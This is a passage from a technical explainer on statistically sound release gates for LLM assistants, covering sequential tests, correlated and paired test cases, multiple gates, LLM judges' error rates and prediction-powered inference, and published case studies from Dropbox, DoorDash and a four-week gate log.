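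*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that an IT consulting firm uses for systems that answer questions from documents. The gate estimates the probability that a new version is more than three points worse than the old one. In its stricter setting, it releases the new version if that probability is below 40%, blocks it at 80% or more, and otherwise leaves the decision to a person.

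In simulations of new versions that were truly five points worse, the gate released 33.0% of them with 20 test cases and 22.2% with 200. A plain comparison of scores, allowing a three-point drop, released 41.8% and 29.3%. However, with 200 cases, the gate also held back 23.8% of versions that hadn't changed. When the limit for release was a 50% chance of a real decline instead of 40%, the gate sometimes released more of the worse versions than the plain comparison did. These results aren't surprising, since even the 40% limit allows release with a 39% chance of a real decline, but they show that a team can learn little about a five-point drop from 200 cases.

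### Three verdicts and early stopping

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents a testing tool for agents that can return "inconclusive" as well as "pass" and "fail". A version passes if the whole confidence interval for its success rate is at or above the threshold, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise inconclusive. For example, if the threshold is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of runs, the verdict is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs and a narrow pass after 200. The extra verdict is useful because a failing version needs repairs, while an inconclusive one may only need more testing.

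Adding runs until the verdict is clear raises the risk of a false result if the team recalculates an ordinary test after every batch and stops as soon as it likes the answer. If two versions are equally good and the team checks for a difference at the usual 5% level after each of ten equal batches, it will find one about 19% of the time.

Sequential tests correct for the added risk of error from repeated checks. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from clinical trials that requires stronger evidence at every check. With ten checks, the difference has to exceed about 2.56 standard errors, instead of the 1.96 used for a single check. A team can stop when a score is clearly above or below the threshold, or when a useful improvement has become unlikely. On a set of benchmarks for 206 models, stopping once the score was known to within 2.5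 points saved 80% of the cost. Evaluators can also use a confidence sequence, which *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a series of intervals that stay valid no matter when the evaluator stops.

AgentAssay uses a test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Suppose the shop wants to tell an acceptable version, which succeeds 90% of the time, from an unacceptable one, which succeeds 80% of the time. The test starts at 1 and multiplies by 0.8/0.9 after each success and by 0.2/0.1 after each failure. The result is how many times as likely the runs so far would be at an 80% success rate as at a 90% rate. The version fails when this number reaches 18 and passes when it drops to about 0.105. These limits keep the chance of failing a 90% version to about 5% and the chance of passing an 80% version to about 10%.

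Twenty successes in a row are enough to pass, and five failures in a row are enough to fail. On average, the test takes about 54 runs if the true success rate is 90% or 80%. (Bhardwaj gives 34 for the 80% case, but the paper's formula gives 54.) A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error rates takes about 100.

However, a pass from this test doesn't show that the version is above 90%. A version truly at 85% would pass about half the time, and the test would take about 80 runs on average. If 90% is the minimum, the shop should treat 90% as the unacceptable rate and choose a higher one, such as 95%, as the acceptable rate. A version truly at 95% would then need about 140 runs on average, compared with about 240 for a fixed test.

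### What AgentAssay's numbers mean

Bhardwaj says that a fixed test needs about 100 runs to detect a ten-point drop 90% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. That number is right if the team already knows that the old version succeeds about 90% of the time and needs to test only the new one. The calculation is (1.645√(0.9 × 0.1) + 1.282√(0.8 × 0.2))²/0.1², which is about 101.

The old version's rate is usually an estimate too, so chance affects both scores. Bhardwaj's formula then gives about 214 runs of each version, or 428 in total. A team that ran each version only 100 times would miss many ten-point drops.

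Another problem with AgentAssay's rule for comparing versions is that it counts an observed drop as a regression only if the drop is both statistically significant and at least as large as the smallest drop the team cares about. If that minimum and the true drop are both exactly ten points, the observed drop will be smaller than ten about half the time, however many runs the team adds, so the rule would catch the regression about half the time rather than 90% of the time.

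The experiments covered five models and three kinds of task (online shopping, customer support and programming). They took 7,605 runs and cost $227. Sequential testing stopped after 22 runs instead of 100, a 78% reduction. But every agent in that comparison succeeded in every run, and Bhardwaj didn't introduce any faults. The comparison therefore doesn't show how many runs the method needs when an agent sometimes fails, or how often it detects a regression.

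AgentAssay can also compare "fingerprints" of runs, which record details such as the tools the agent used and the length of its answer. This detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, even though the pass rate stayed at 100%. Such a change could be a reason to look more closely at a new version, but it isn't necessarily a change for the worse. The paper also reports a 100% saving from analysing recorded runs. As Bhardwaj acknowledges, this can't replace testing a new version, which has no recorded runs yet.

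The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) notes that even with early stopping, comparing two closely matched models may take almost the full test set. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that the cases must come in random order. If R3 began with the easy refunds, the shop might stop with a pass before the assistant reached a hard one.

*PACE* (2026) tested agents that repeatedly modify themselves. When an agent kept every change that seemed to help, 30–42% of those changes were not real improvements. A sequential test kept only the one real improvement in each run. A fixed-size test did equally well, so in that experiment the benefit came from testing changes properly, not from stopping early.

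### Cases that fail together

All of these calculations assume that the cases are independent. Suppose the shop writes ten warranty questions about each of 40 product pages. If the retrieval step can't find a page, all ten questions about it will probably fail, so the 400 questions provide much less information than 400 independent questions would.

A common approximation for the effective number of cases is *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the total number of questions, *m* is the number of questions per page and *r* is the correlation between results on the same page. If *m* is 10 and *r* is 0.3, the 400 questions are equivalent to about 108 independent ones. A score of 93% then has an interval of about 87% to 96%, instead of 90% to 95%.

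*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) helped bring this problem to evaluators' attention. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was about three times as large once Miller accounted for the shared passages. About a ninth as many independent questions would give the same precision. Miller's correction relies on having many groups of related questions, though. Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals were still too narrow in small tests, while a Bayesian model that allowed difficulty to vary between groups worked well.

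Repeated runs of the same case are also related. Running each request in R3 three times gives 1,200 runs but still only 400 requests, which is why R3 counts each request once. Repeats make the result for each request more reliable. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single runs of a small Llama model with the majority result of 20 runs. The two agreed on whether the model refused for 92.5% of prompts. With three runs, agreement rose to 95%.

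The gains from repeating questions soon level off, however. Miller gives an example where the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Asking each question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and asking it four times reduces it by half, but further repeats can never reduce it by more than two-thirds. After a few repeats, the shop should spend its money on new requests.

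### Testing both versions on the same cases

When the shop compares two versions, related results are an advantage. If both versions handle the same requests, a hard request is likely to lower both scores, and its difficulty largely cancels out of the difference. Suppose the old and new versions both attempt 400 requests:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 360 | 8 |
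| **Old version wrong** | 20 | 12 |

The old version scores 92% and the new one 95%. If the shop treats these as scores on separate samples, the 95% interval for the improvement runs from about −0.4 to 6.4 points, so there may be no improvement. But the two versions differ on only 28 requests, and the new one is right on 20 of those. A paired analysis gives an interval of about 0.4 to 5.6 points, which is good evidence that the new version is better. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* makes this comparison with McNemar's test, which uses only the requests on which the versions differ.

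Pairing requires only keeping the result of each case. Zeloni and colleagues' gate doesn't use pairing and treats the two versions' results as independent even when they come from the same cases. They defend this as cautious because it overstates the uncertainty and sends more versions to a person for review, but they plan to add a paired comparison.

Detecting a small difference takes many test cases, even with pairing. In one of Miller's examples, detecting a three-point difference 80% of the time takes 969 questions with pairing and about 1,450 without it.

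### Many gates, many attempts

Even if each gate is tested carefully, the gates together can block too many good versions. If ten independent gates each wrongly block a good version 5% of the time, at least one will block it 40% of the time, as with the ten guardrails earlier. The figure is usually lower in practice because a version that does well on one measure tends to do well on others.

The shop has to cut the false-block rate at each gate to about 0.5% to give the version a 95% chance of passing all ten gates. If the version's true score is 95% and the threshold is 90%, each test then needs about 530 cases instead of about 360.

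The shop doesn't have to make each gate stricter to prevent false passes, because a version that is truly below the threshold on one measure must still pass that gate, regardless of the others. Zhang and colleagues prove that testing every group of users at the 5% level keeps the overall chance of releasing a harmful version at or below 5%. Their simulated upgrades were worse for one group.

Statisticians often correct for running many tests by requiring stronger evidence from each. If the shop assumes versions are good until shown to be bad, this correction makes harm harder to prove. With the correction, the "no detected harm" rule released a harmful version 92.7% of the time with one group to check and 99.7% with 32. AgentAssay applies this kind of correction when testing for regressions across several tasks, so adding tasks could make it less likely to detect a decline in any one of them.

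Unlike multiple gates, repeated attempts make a version more likely to pass. If a version has a 20% chance of passing and the team can test it five times on fresh samples, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. This can happen without cheating, since an engineer might change a few words in the prompt after each failure, honestly believe that the new version is better, and run the test again.

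In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a team tested each of 100 candidates at the 5% level. All were slightly too harmful to release, but at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% among the candidates reduced this to 3.0%. Zhang and colleagues suggest a simpler approach for most teams: choose the best candidate on a separate set of development cases, then test only that one at the gate, once.

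If the shop wants to allow five attempts, it can require a higher score from the start. With 400 cases and a threshold of 90%, dividing the usual 2.5% chance of a false pass among five attempts raises the required number of correct answers from 372 to 376. This works only if the engineers prepare all five versions before they see any results. If they study the failures from one attempt to improve the next version, they need new cases, because each reuse makes the test set a less reliable measure.

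## Can another language model do the grading?

Supporting a 0.1% limit on severe errors takes about 3,000 graded replies. At two minutes per reply, a warranty specialist would need 100 hours to grade each new version. A program can check refunds against the ledger, but it can't tell whether an explanation of a guarantee leaves out something important. Many teams give this job to an LLM judge, a language model that follows grading instructions to mark each reply as acceptable or not. A judge is fast and cheap, but it makes mistakes, and the shop has to measure them before using the judge's score at a release gate.

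### Missed failures and false alarms

A judge can miss a real failure or flag a good reply. The rates that describe these errors use "positive" to mean a failure, just as a positive medical test means disease. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good replies that it flags.

To measure them, the shop's specialists label 200 replies, and the judge then grades the same ones:

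| | Judge flags | Judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **20 real failures** | 12 | 8 |
| **180 good replies** | 2 | 178 |

The judge's true positive rate is 60% and its false positive rate is about 1%. Its grades match the specialists' on 95% of replies. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is about 0.68, a level researchers usually call "substantial agreement". But the judge labels only 14 replies as failures, when there are 20.

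Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against treating high agreement as a reason to use raw judge scores. In Arawjo's simulations, for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". Agreement measures count how often the judge is wrong, but a comparison can be wrong because the errors are all in the same direction.

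The direction of the bias depends on how good the system is. With the shop's judge, missed failures and false alarms cancel out when the true failure rate is about 2.4%. The judge reports too few failures above that rate and too many below it. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, which overstates the accuracy of systems that are right less than 75% of the time and understates the accuracy of better ones. An imperfect judge therefore makes good and bad systems look more alike. The shop's judge would report a real improvement of five percentage points as about three.

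Judges also have preferences unrelated to quality. Arawjo lists biases towards longer answers, confident answers, answers in a particular position and the judge's own writing. If a new prompt makes the assistant wordier, its score may rise for that reason alone. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) tries to reduce such biases by correcting the judge separately for different groups of cases, but cautions that the method may not protect groups missing from the labelled data. If the specialists label no replies to customers who write in broken English, the shop won't know how the judge grades those replies.

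Agreement between language model judges and people varies a lot. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared two judges with the votes of Chatbot Arena users. Agreement can be summarized as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. One of the judges, GPT-5.2, scored 0.46 on answers from Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 0.14 on answers from Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B. Both figures are rough because each comes from fewer than 50 votes. Also, a voter who disagrees with the judge isn't necessarily right.

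*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used exam questions with an answer key, which removes differences of taste. Two judges scored between 0.40 and 0.67 on maths and between 0.09 and 0.53 on biology. Neither study shows how often a judge would agree with experts who read a whole reply, as the shop's specialists do. So the shop has to compare the judge with its own specialists rather than rely on a figure from elsewhere.

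### Correcting the threshold

Suppose the shop allows 10% of warranty replies to fail. Comparing the judge's reported rate directly with 10% is too lenient, because a version that actually fails 15% of the time would get a reported rate of about 9.9% and probably pass.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, keep the limit on the true failure rate but work out what the judge would report at that limit. Among 1,000 replies from a version that fails exactly 10% of the time, 100 are failures and 900 are good. The judge flags 60 of the failures and nine of the good replies, so it reports 69 failures, or 6.9%. In general, if the true failure rate is *R*:

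reported rate = *R* × TPR + (1 − *R*) × FPR

Replacing *R* with the allowed failure rate and rearranging gives:

reported rate at the limit = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × allowed failure rate

With the shop's numbers, a true rate of 10% gives an expected reported rate of 0.01 + 0.59 × 0.10, or 6.9%. The expected reported rate rises with the true rate as long as the TPR is higher than the FPR, so the true rate is below 10% exactly when the expected reported rate is below 6.9%.

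The shop can't use 6.9% as the passing mark, though, because it has only estimates of the judge's error rates and of the rate the judge would report on all replies. Feng and colleagues lower the mark to allow for both. If the judge grades 2,000 replies, the uncertainty has three parts:

| Source | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 judged replies | 0.069 × 0.931 / 2,000 | 0.000032 | 16% |
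| 20 labelled failures | 0.10² × 0.60 × 0.40 / 20 | 0.000120 | 61% |
| 180 labelled good replies | 0.90² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 180 | 0.000045 | 23% |

The variances add up to about 0.000197, and the square root of that is 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points. For a 5% chance of a false pass, the formula subtracts 1.645 times this amount, or 2.3 points. The passing mark falls from 6.9% to about 4.6%, so the system passes only if the judge flags at most 91 of the 2,000 replies.

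Most of the uncertainty comes from the 20 labelled failures, because they are the only evidence of how many failures the judge misses. If the judge had caught 14 of them instead of 12, the estimated TPR would be 70% instead of 60%. Labelling 60 more failures would raise the passing mark to 5.2%, while increasing the number of judged replies to 20,000 would raise it only to 4.8%.

If the specialists look for those failures only among replies the judge has flagged, they will never see the ones it missed, and the TPR will look much too high. Random sampling avoids this, but at a 10% failure rate it takes about 600 more labels to find 60 failures. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten good and ten bad answers, then using the judge's errors on those to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

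### Do the judge's labels help?

Feng and colleagues tested the method on small language models that classify toxic comments and hate speech, and on the safety of replies from an older chatbot, Alpaca 7B. The judges were open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In 1,000 trials for each setting, the corrected test kept false passes at about the intended 5%, but how often it blocked a good system depended on the judge.

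In a simulation with 100 human labels and 10,000 judged cases, Feng and colleagues fixed the judge's true positive rate at 95% and raised its false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 5%, the judge-based test blocked far fewer good systems than a test using only the human labels. At 50%, it did no better than the human-only test, and sometimes did worse. An ideal version of the test, which used the judge's exact error rates, beat every practical method, so much of the difficulty comes from estimating those rates with few labels.

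They derive a condition for when the judge helps. If there are plenty of judged cases, the corrected test is better than human labels alone only if (TPR − FPR)² is greater than:

[*a*² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*R* + (1 − *a*)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − *R*)] / [*R*(1 − *R*)]

Here *a* is the allowed failure rate and *R* is the true one. For the shop's judge at the 10% limit, the left side is 0.348 and the right side is 0.366, so the judge narrowly fails. The shop would do slightly better to ignore the judge's 2,000 verdicts and use only the 200 human labels.

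The difference is larger for a version that deserves to pass. Suppose a version truly fails 5% of the time, and the specialists label 200 of its replies at random, of which about ten will be failures:

| Evidence | Approximate chance that the version passes |
|---|---|
| 200 human labels alone | 87% |
| With 2,000 verdicts from a judge that catches 60% of failures | 51% |
| With 2,000 verdicts from a judge that catches 90% of failures | 96% |

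Both judges wrongly flag 1% of good replies. The weaker one makes the test much worse, because the shop has only ten examples from which to estimate how many failures that judge missed.

The 5% limit on false passes is also less reliable with so few failures. Feng and colleagues' proof allows for an extra error that shrinks as the samples grow. In one of their examples, with only 25 labelled tweets, the judge caught all eight failures and wrongly flagged nine of the other 17. The corrected test passed a classifier that was wrong 41% of the time, although the limit was 30%. A test using only the 25 human labels would have blocked it. With another 25 tweets, which happened to include only three failures, the corrected test blocked the classifier and the human labels alone would have passed it.

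These examples also show that the formula understates uncertainty when the judge catches every labelled failure. TPR(1 − TPR) is then zero, so the calculation treats the TPR as certain even if there were only three failures. Lee and colleagues avoid this in their confidence interval by adding one correct and one incorrect verdict to each count. A shop that uses the corrected threshold should do the same.

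### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), starts from the failure rate in the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust it. Suppose the specialists find failures in 10% of the 200 labelled replies, and the judge flags 7% of the same replies but 5% of the 2,000 others. The judge's lower rate on the larger sample suggests that the labelled replies happened to contain slightly more failures than usual. PPI subtracts the difference of two percentage points from the specialists' 10% and estimates a failure rate of 8%.

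The general formula is:

estimate = human rate on labelled cases + λ × (judge's rate on the other cases − judge's rate on labelled cases)

In the original method, λ is 1. A later version, PPI++, sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge's verdicts are almost unrelated to the human labels, λ is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels, so using the judge wastes money but does little harm to the estimate.

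The shop's judge makes the failure-rate estimate more precise when used with PPI++, but not when its rate is corrected for its TPR and FPR. At a true failure rate of 10%, 200 human labels alone give a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points, compared with about 2.4 for the corrected rate and 1.6 for PPI++. The specialists would have to grade about 360 replies to match the precision of PPI++ without the judge.

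Chen and colleagues prove that with large samples, even basic PPI is more precise than the error-rate correction, unless the judge is perfect. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, using a tenth of the data as labels. The 90% confidence intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide, while the error-rate correction gave nearly useless intervals of 76 to 96 points. Intervals based on raw judge scores were narrow but never contained the true value in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair. Feng and colleagues also found that PPI usually blocked fewer good systems than their own test. They still prefer to estimate the TPR and FPR because these show what kind of mistakes a judge makes and help a team choose a better one.

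A more serious objection, from Lee and colleagues, is that PPI can give a biased answer if the labelled cases differ from the cases under test, for example because staff labelled replies from a month with few complaints. The error-rate correction avoids this problem as long as the judge's TPR and FPR are the same in both sets, but they may not be, since a judge may miss more failures on difficult questions. If the shop draws its labelled replies at random from the version it is testing, the objection doesn't apply, and PPI++ is the better choice.

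Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using with PPI if the squared correlation between its scores and the human scores is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The shop's judge reaches about 0.49. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. A release gate will usually need far more, because 15 random replies may not include any failures.

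### Judges that abstain

A judge can be allowed to abstain when it is unsure. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), the judge decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct, and its uncertainty comes from the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false". If it is confident enough, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise, the system searches the web, adds the top three results to the judge's prompt and runs the judge again. If the judge is still too uncertain, it abstains and marks the case for human review.

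Badshah and colleagues decide how much uncertainty to accept by using cases where they already know the right verdict. They choose the cut-offs that accept the most verdicts while keeping an upper confidence limit on the error rate below a target. They tested this with four small judge models, two models answering the questions and four sets of questions. In all 32 combinations, the average error rate among accepted verdicts stayed within the target.

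The judges were much more useful when they could search the web. With a target error rate of 20%, the share of one judge's verdicts that were accepted rose from 7% to 82% on a set of real search questions. But with a stricter target of 5%, no judge graded more than 21% of the answers, and most graded almost none. These are small models, and a stronger judge could probably grade more. The judges' verdicts were checked against those of another language model, which compared the answers with reference answers, so the measured error rates include that model's mistakes.

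A release gate needs more than a low error rate from the judge. If 5% of the assistant's replies are failures, a judge that passes every reply is wrong 5% of the time, so it meets a 5% error target without catching any failures. The shop has to check the true positive rate (TPR), the share of failures the judge catches, separately on accepted verdicts.

It also has to include the cases the judge didn't grade, because these are likely to be the hard ones. Suppose the judge grades 1,600 of 2,000 replies, flags 4% of those as failures and abstains on the other 400. Reporting a 4% failure rate would leave out a fifth of the test. The specialists check all 400 and find 100 failures. They also check a random 160 of the 1,600 graded replies and find eight failures. Each of those 160 stands for ten replies, so the eight failures represent about 80. The estimated failure rate is (100 + 80) / 2,000,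 or 9%.

This is a simple case of using a judge to direct human review. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a software library for these methods, including an extension of PPI in which people are more likely to label the cases where the judge is least certain. The calculation then gives more weight to labels for cases that people were unlikely to check, as with the shop's 160. This can save a lot of expert time, but people must still check some of the confident verdicts. If the shop's specialists had checked only the 400 uncertain replies, they would have missed failures that the judge confidently accepted.

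### When the judge or the system changes

These corrections depend on measurements of one judge grading one system's replies. If the shop switches to a different judge or rewrites its grading instructions, the old TPR and FPR no longer apply. The specialists' labels are still valid, so the shop only needs to run the new judge on the same 200 replies and recalculate. It should do this whenever a supplier updates the model behind the judge, and keep the judge's exact version in the threshold statement.

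The shop also needs one set of labelled replies for choosing a judge and another for measuring its error rates. If an engineer tries 20 sets of grading instructions on the 200 labelled replies and keeps the best, the error rates measured on those replies will be too low, just as the best of 20 prompts gets an inflated score.

Badshah and colleagues tested one kind of change by repeating their web searches for two of the question sets about three months later. Many of the results were different, but the old cut-offs still kept the error rate within the target.

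A change to the system under test is harder to handle, because it may change which failures the judge detects. Suppose a new model writes more convincing wrong answers, and the judge now catches only 30% of failures. A version that fails 12% of the time would then have a reported failure rate of about 4.5%, just under the 4.6% maximum for passing. The old labels would not reveal the problem, because they all come from the old system.

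Fiedler found a severe case of this on the biology questions. Google's Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. One judge, Mistral Large, was much better at recognising Qwen's errors than Gemma's, with a TPR minus FPR of 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma. Its raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. When Fiedler applied one set of error rates to both models, the "corrected" result put Gemma 33 points behind, and the 95% confidence interval excluded any advantage for Gemma. The correction divides by TPR minus FPR, so it greatly magnifies any mistake in the error rates when that number is small.

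PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval also missed the true difference. Using old labels with PPI++ wouldn't have avoided the problem. Fiedler shows that making PPI unbiased with labels from another model turns it into the error-rate correction, with the same weakness.

Fiedler recommends measuring TPR minus FPR for each model and checking whether the two values differ. If they clearly differ, the team can't share labels between the models, but sharing isn't necessarily safe if they don't. On the maths questions, the difference was small enough to be chance, and the models' true accuracies were almost equal. Yet with the same judge, sharing error rates still produced a statistically significant gap of 8.9 points.

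The shop therefore needs some fresh human labels for each version that could fail in new ways, and certainly after a change of model. With only 50 labels and a 10% failure rate, it will find about five failures, too few to estimate a new TPR. But if the judge misses all five, the shop has good reason to stop relying on its score and have the specialists grade more replies.

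## How does a release gate work when a version fails?

Suppose customers complain that the shop's assistant writes long replies, so an engineer adds "Answer in no more than three sentences" to the system prompt. A three-sentence reply about a faulty kettle may leave out the free postage, which the warranty specialists count as a failure. The release gate has to catch this before the new prompt reaches customers.

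### From the edit to a decision

The first checks are ordinary software tests that take seconds and don't involve a language model. They check that the prompt loads, the website can display the replies and the assistant still can't refund more than £100. If any test fails, the edit goes back to the engineer.

The assistant then answers a small set of test questions. Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia (2025), in *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale*, describe this step for Dash, an assistant from Dropbox that searches a company's documents. Each proposed change triggers about 150 questions, and the graded results arrive in under ten minutes. The questions include some that the documents can't answer and some in languages other than English. Dropbox treats failures differently depending on the measure:

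| Type of measure | Example | If a change fails |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no check | The answer cites a source | The change can't go forward |
| Numerical limit | Source F1 of at least 0.85; 95% of replies within 5 seconds | Dropbox blocks the change |
| Graded quality | Tone, formatting | Dropbox records the score and watches the trend |

Source F1 combines precision and recall for the documents that the system retrieves. A set of 150 questions can't reliably reveal a drop of two or three percentage points, but it will usually reveal a prompt edit that stops the assistant citing its sources. Kulkarni and colleagues were surprised by how many regressions came from prompt edits instead of new models, and found that changing one word could badly damage citation accuracy.

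Changes that pass go on to larger and more varied tests with stricter thresholds. Engineers also check 5–10% of the regression tests by hand for each release. For an agent, the larger test may consist of whole conversations. *Building Ask DoorDash (Part 3)* (Xu, Flores and Jain, 2026) describes how the delivery company DoorDash tests its ordering assistant. A language model plays the customer in 50 scenarios, eight times each. The tests use saved data instead of live shop inventories so that every run starts from the same conditions. The 400 conversations take about 20 minutes, compared with more than six hours when a developer typed the customer's side.

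The shop's three-sentence version passes the refund test but answers only 336 of 400 warranty questions correctly. That is 84%, with an interval of about 80% to 87%, and the threshold is 90%, so the gate rejects the version. The engineer reads the failures, finds that most of the wrong replies omit a condition, and rewrites her instruction to ask for short replies that keep anything affecting what the customer should do. Because she has now studied those failures, the next version must be tested on new questions.

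### Which failures should block a release?

A score far below its threshold is easy to deal with, but the right response is less obvious if the judge crashes on 30 replies or if one reply in 400 contains another customer's address.

The gate that Zeloni and colleagues built for a consulting firm gives each test case one of four results: promote, manual review, block or "not evaluable". Each measure has a setting that determines whether a failure blocks the version, requires manual review or only appears in the report. Critical failures on a fixed list always block the version, even if somebody has set the measure to report-only by mistake. These include personal data or passwords in a reply, forbidden phrases, and answers based on the wrong version of a document.

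Missing evidence never counts as a pass. If the judge abstains or returns anything other than a valid score, the case goes to a person.

In this gate, a measure that depends on an LLM judge starts in review-only mode. It can block versions only after the team has compared the judge with human labels for that system, preferably on at least 100 cases. A test by Zeloni and colleagues of a cheap judge on 1,200 answers shows why this comparison matters. The judge returned valid scores and plausible explanations every time, but it was barely better than chance at telling supported answers from unsupported ones (0.60, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1).

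One part of the design would be hard to use with a large test set: a single case marked for review sends the whole version to a person. If each of 200 cases has a 1% chance of this, only 13% of versions avoid review. The gate's comparison of old and new versions also asks for help often when there are few cases. In simulations with 20 test cases, it held back 49% of versions that hadn't changed and 29% of those that were truly five points better. Reviewers who are called to nearly every release may start approving by habit, so the shop should save them for results that need judgement:

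| Result | What the shop does |
|---|---|
| A payment to the wrong person, or another customer's data in a reply | Blocks the version, even for one case |
| A score whose whole interval is below the threshold | Blocks the version |
| A score too close to the threshold to call | Holds the version while the limit's owner decides whether to pay for more cases |
| Missing grades | Has a specialist grade those replies |
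| A less friendly tone | Records the score |

The reviewer decides whether the evidence is right. If the version did fail, releasing it requires a waiver. The reviewer's record should therefore explain any error in the evidence, not just say "Looked fine to me." It might read: "The judge rejected replies 112 and 307 because it applied last year's postage rule. Both specialists accept them, which brings the total to 372 correct out of 400." The reviewer should also check some replies that the judge accepted, because reviewing rejections alone can only raise the score.

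The record has to identify the exact model, prompt, documents, test set and grader the team used. Zeloni and colleagues save a copy of the test set and the gate's settings with every run, so someone can check the decision after both have changed.

### Staged release and rollback

A version that passes can still do badly with real customers, who ask questions the test set doesn't contain. The shop can limit the damage with a staged release, which gives the new version to a small, random share of customers first.

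Suppose the shop gets 5,000 warranty questions a week, and the new version gives unacceptable replies 20% of the time instead of 10%. Releasing it to everyone would cause about 500 extra bad replies in the first week. Releasing it to 5% of customers would cause about 25, and staff who graded all 250 replies would almost certainly notice. If the failure rate rose only from 10% to 12%, they would see about five extra bad replies and couldn't tell them from chance. A staged release is therefore good at catching large failures but can't replace a proper test.

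The shop should compare the two versions over the same days, since a product recall could make everyone's questions harder. It should also decide beforehand which results would widen the release and which would end it.

After release, Dropbox keeps grading a sample of live replies with the measures it used in testing. It tracks the results over periods such as one, six and 24 hours, alerts staff when a result crosses a limit, and can return to the previous version automatically. *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses* (Jumani and Meyerzon, 2026) reports that Dropbox's newer graders also examine how the assistant searched and used its tools.

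A rollback should restore the whole system, including the model, prompt, documents and tool settings. If the shop restores only the old prompt and keeps the new model, it has released a combination that nobody has tested. Rolling back doesn't recover a refund that went to the wrong person, so the shop also needs to record which version handled each conversation. Staff can then find the customers affected.

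### Maiorano's study of 38 runs

Few companies publish the decisions their gates have made. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, by Maiorano, lists every decision over four weeks for one system, an internal assistant for marketing analysis that the company had not yet released to customers. Eight specialised agents, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, work together to answer each question. When engineers merged a change, the gate ran the system on a bank of test questions, which grew from 59 to 133. A few runs used smaller sets. The gate had five measures:

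| Measure | What it counts | Required | Results in 38 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | Tests completed with no detected problem | At least 80% | 91.5–100% |
| Context preservation | Research conversations in which the system keeps track of earlier messages | At least 90% | 100% every time |
| Latency | Time within which 95% of replies arrive | Under 15 seconds | 8.0–14.6 seconds |
| Safety | Safety tests passed | At least 95% | 96–100% |
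| Evidence coverage | Answers needing outside research that cite a source | At least 80% | 50–100% |

The gate promotes a version that meets all five thresholds. It orders a "rollback" if any measure falls below 70% of its required level. For evidence coverage, that cutoff is 56%. Customers didn't have these versions yet, so a rollback here means a rejection. If a version misses a threshold but no measure falls below its rollback cutoff, the result is a "hold", and engineers investigate.

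The gate promoted 36 runs and rejected the first two in the series. Both rejected runs had evidence coverage of 50% and passed every other check.

Maiorano then recalculated the decisions with some measures removed. Without evidence coverage, the gate would have promoted all 38 runs, including two "severe" failures. Removing the safety measure changed none of the decisions. Maiorano concludes that evidence coverage was the main way of detecting severe regressions.

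This argument is circular because the study classes those two runs as severe based on the gate's own evidence score. No version failed any other measure, so removing that one was bound to let every version through. Keeping evidence coverage and deleting the other four measures would give the same 38 decisions. The study has no separate evidence, such as a blind human review, that the two rejected versions were worse than the others. It also can't show that they were regressions, since the series contains no earlier version to compare them with.

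The evidence score may also rest on very few questions. The study doesn't report how many, but the only scores below 100% were 50%, 86% and 90%, which would fit one out of two, six out of seven and nine out of ten. If the first two runs had only two relevant questions each, one missing citation was enough for a rejection. The only possible scores would then be 0%, 50% and 100%, all outside the range for a hold, which might help explain why the gate never held a run. The score also counts a citation whether or not the source supports the answer.

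Task success stayed at least 11 points above its minimum, so a version could have become much worse and still passed. Safety and latency came closer to their limits.

Anyone copying the gate should be careful with the published pseudocode. It sets evidence coverage to 100% when no question needs outside research, which turns missing evidence into a perfect score. It also treats latency below the limit as a failure. The pseudocode as written wouldn't have promoted any of the 38 runs, so the real gate must have used a different rule. The safety calculation also seems to be backwards, because it counts an attack as safely handled if the system didn't block it.

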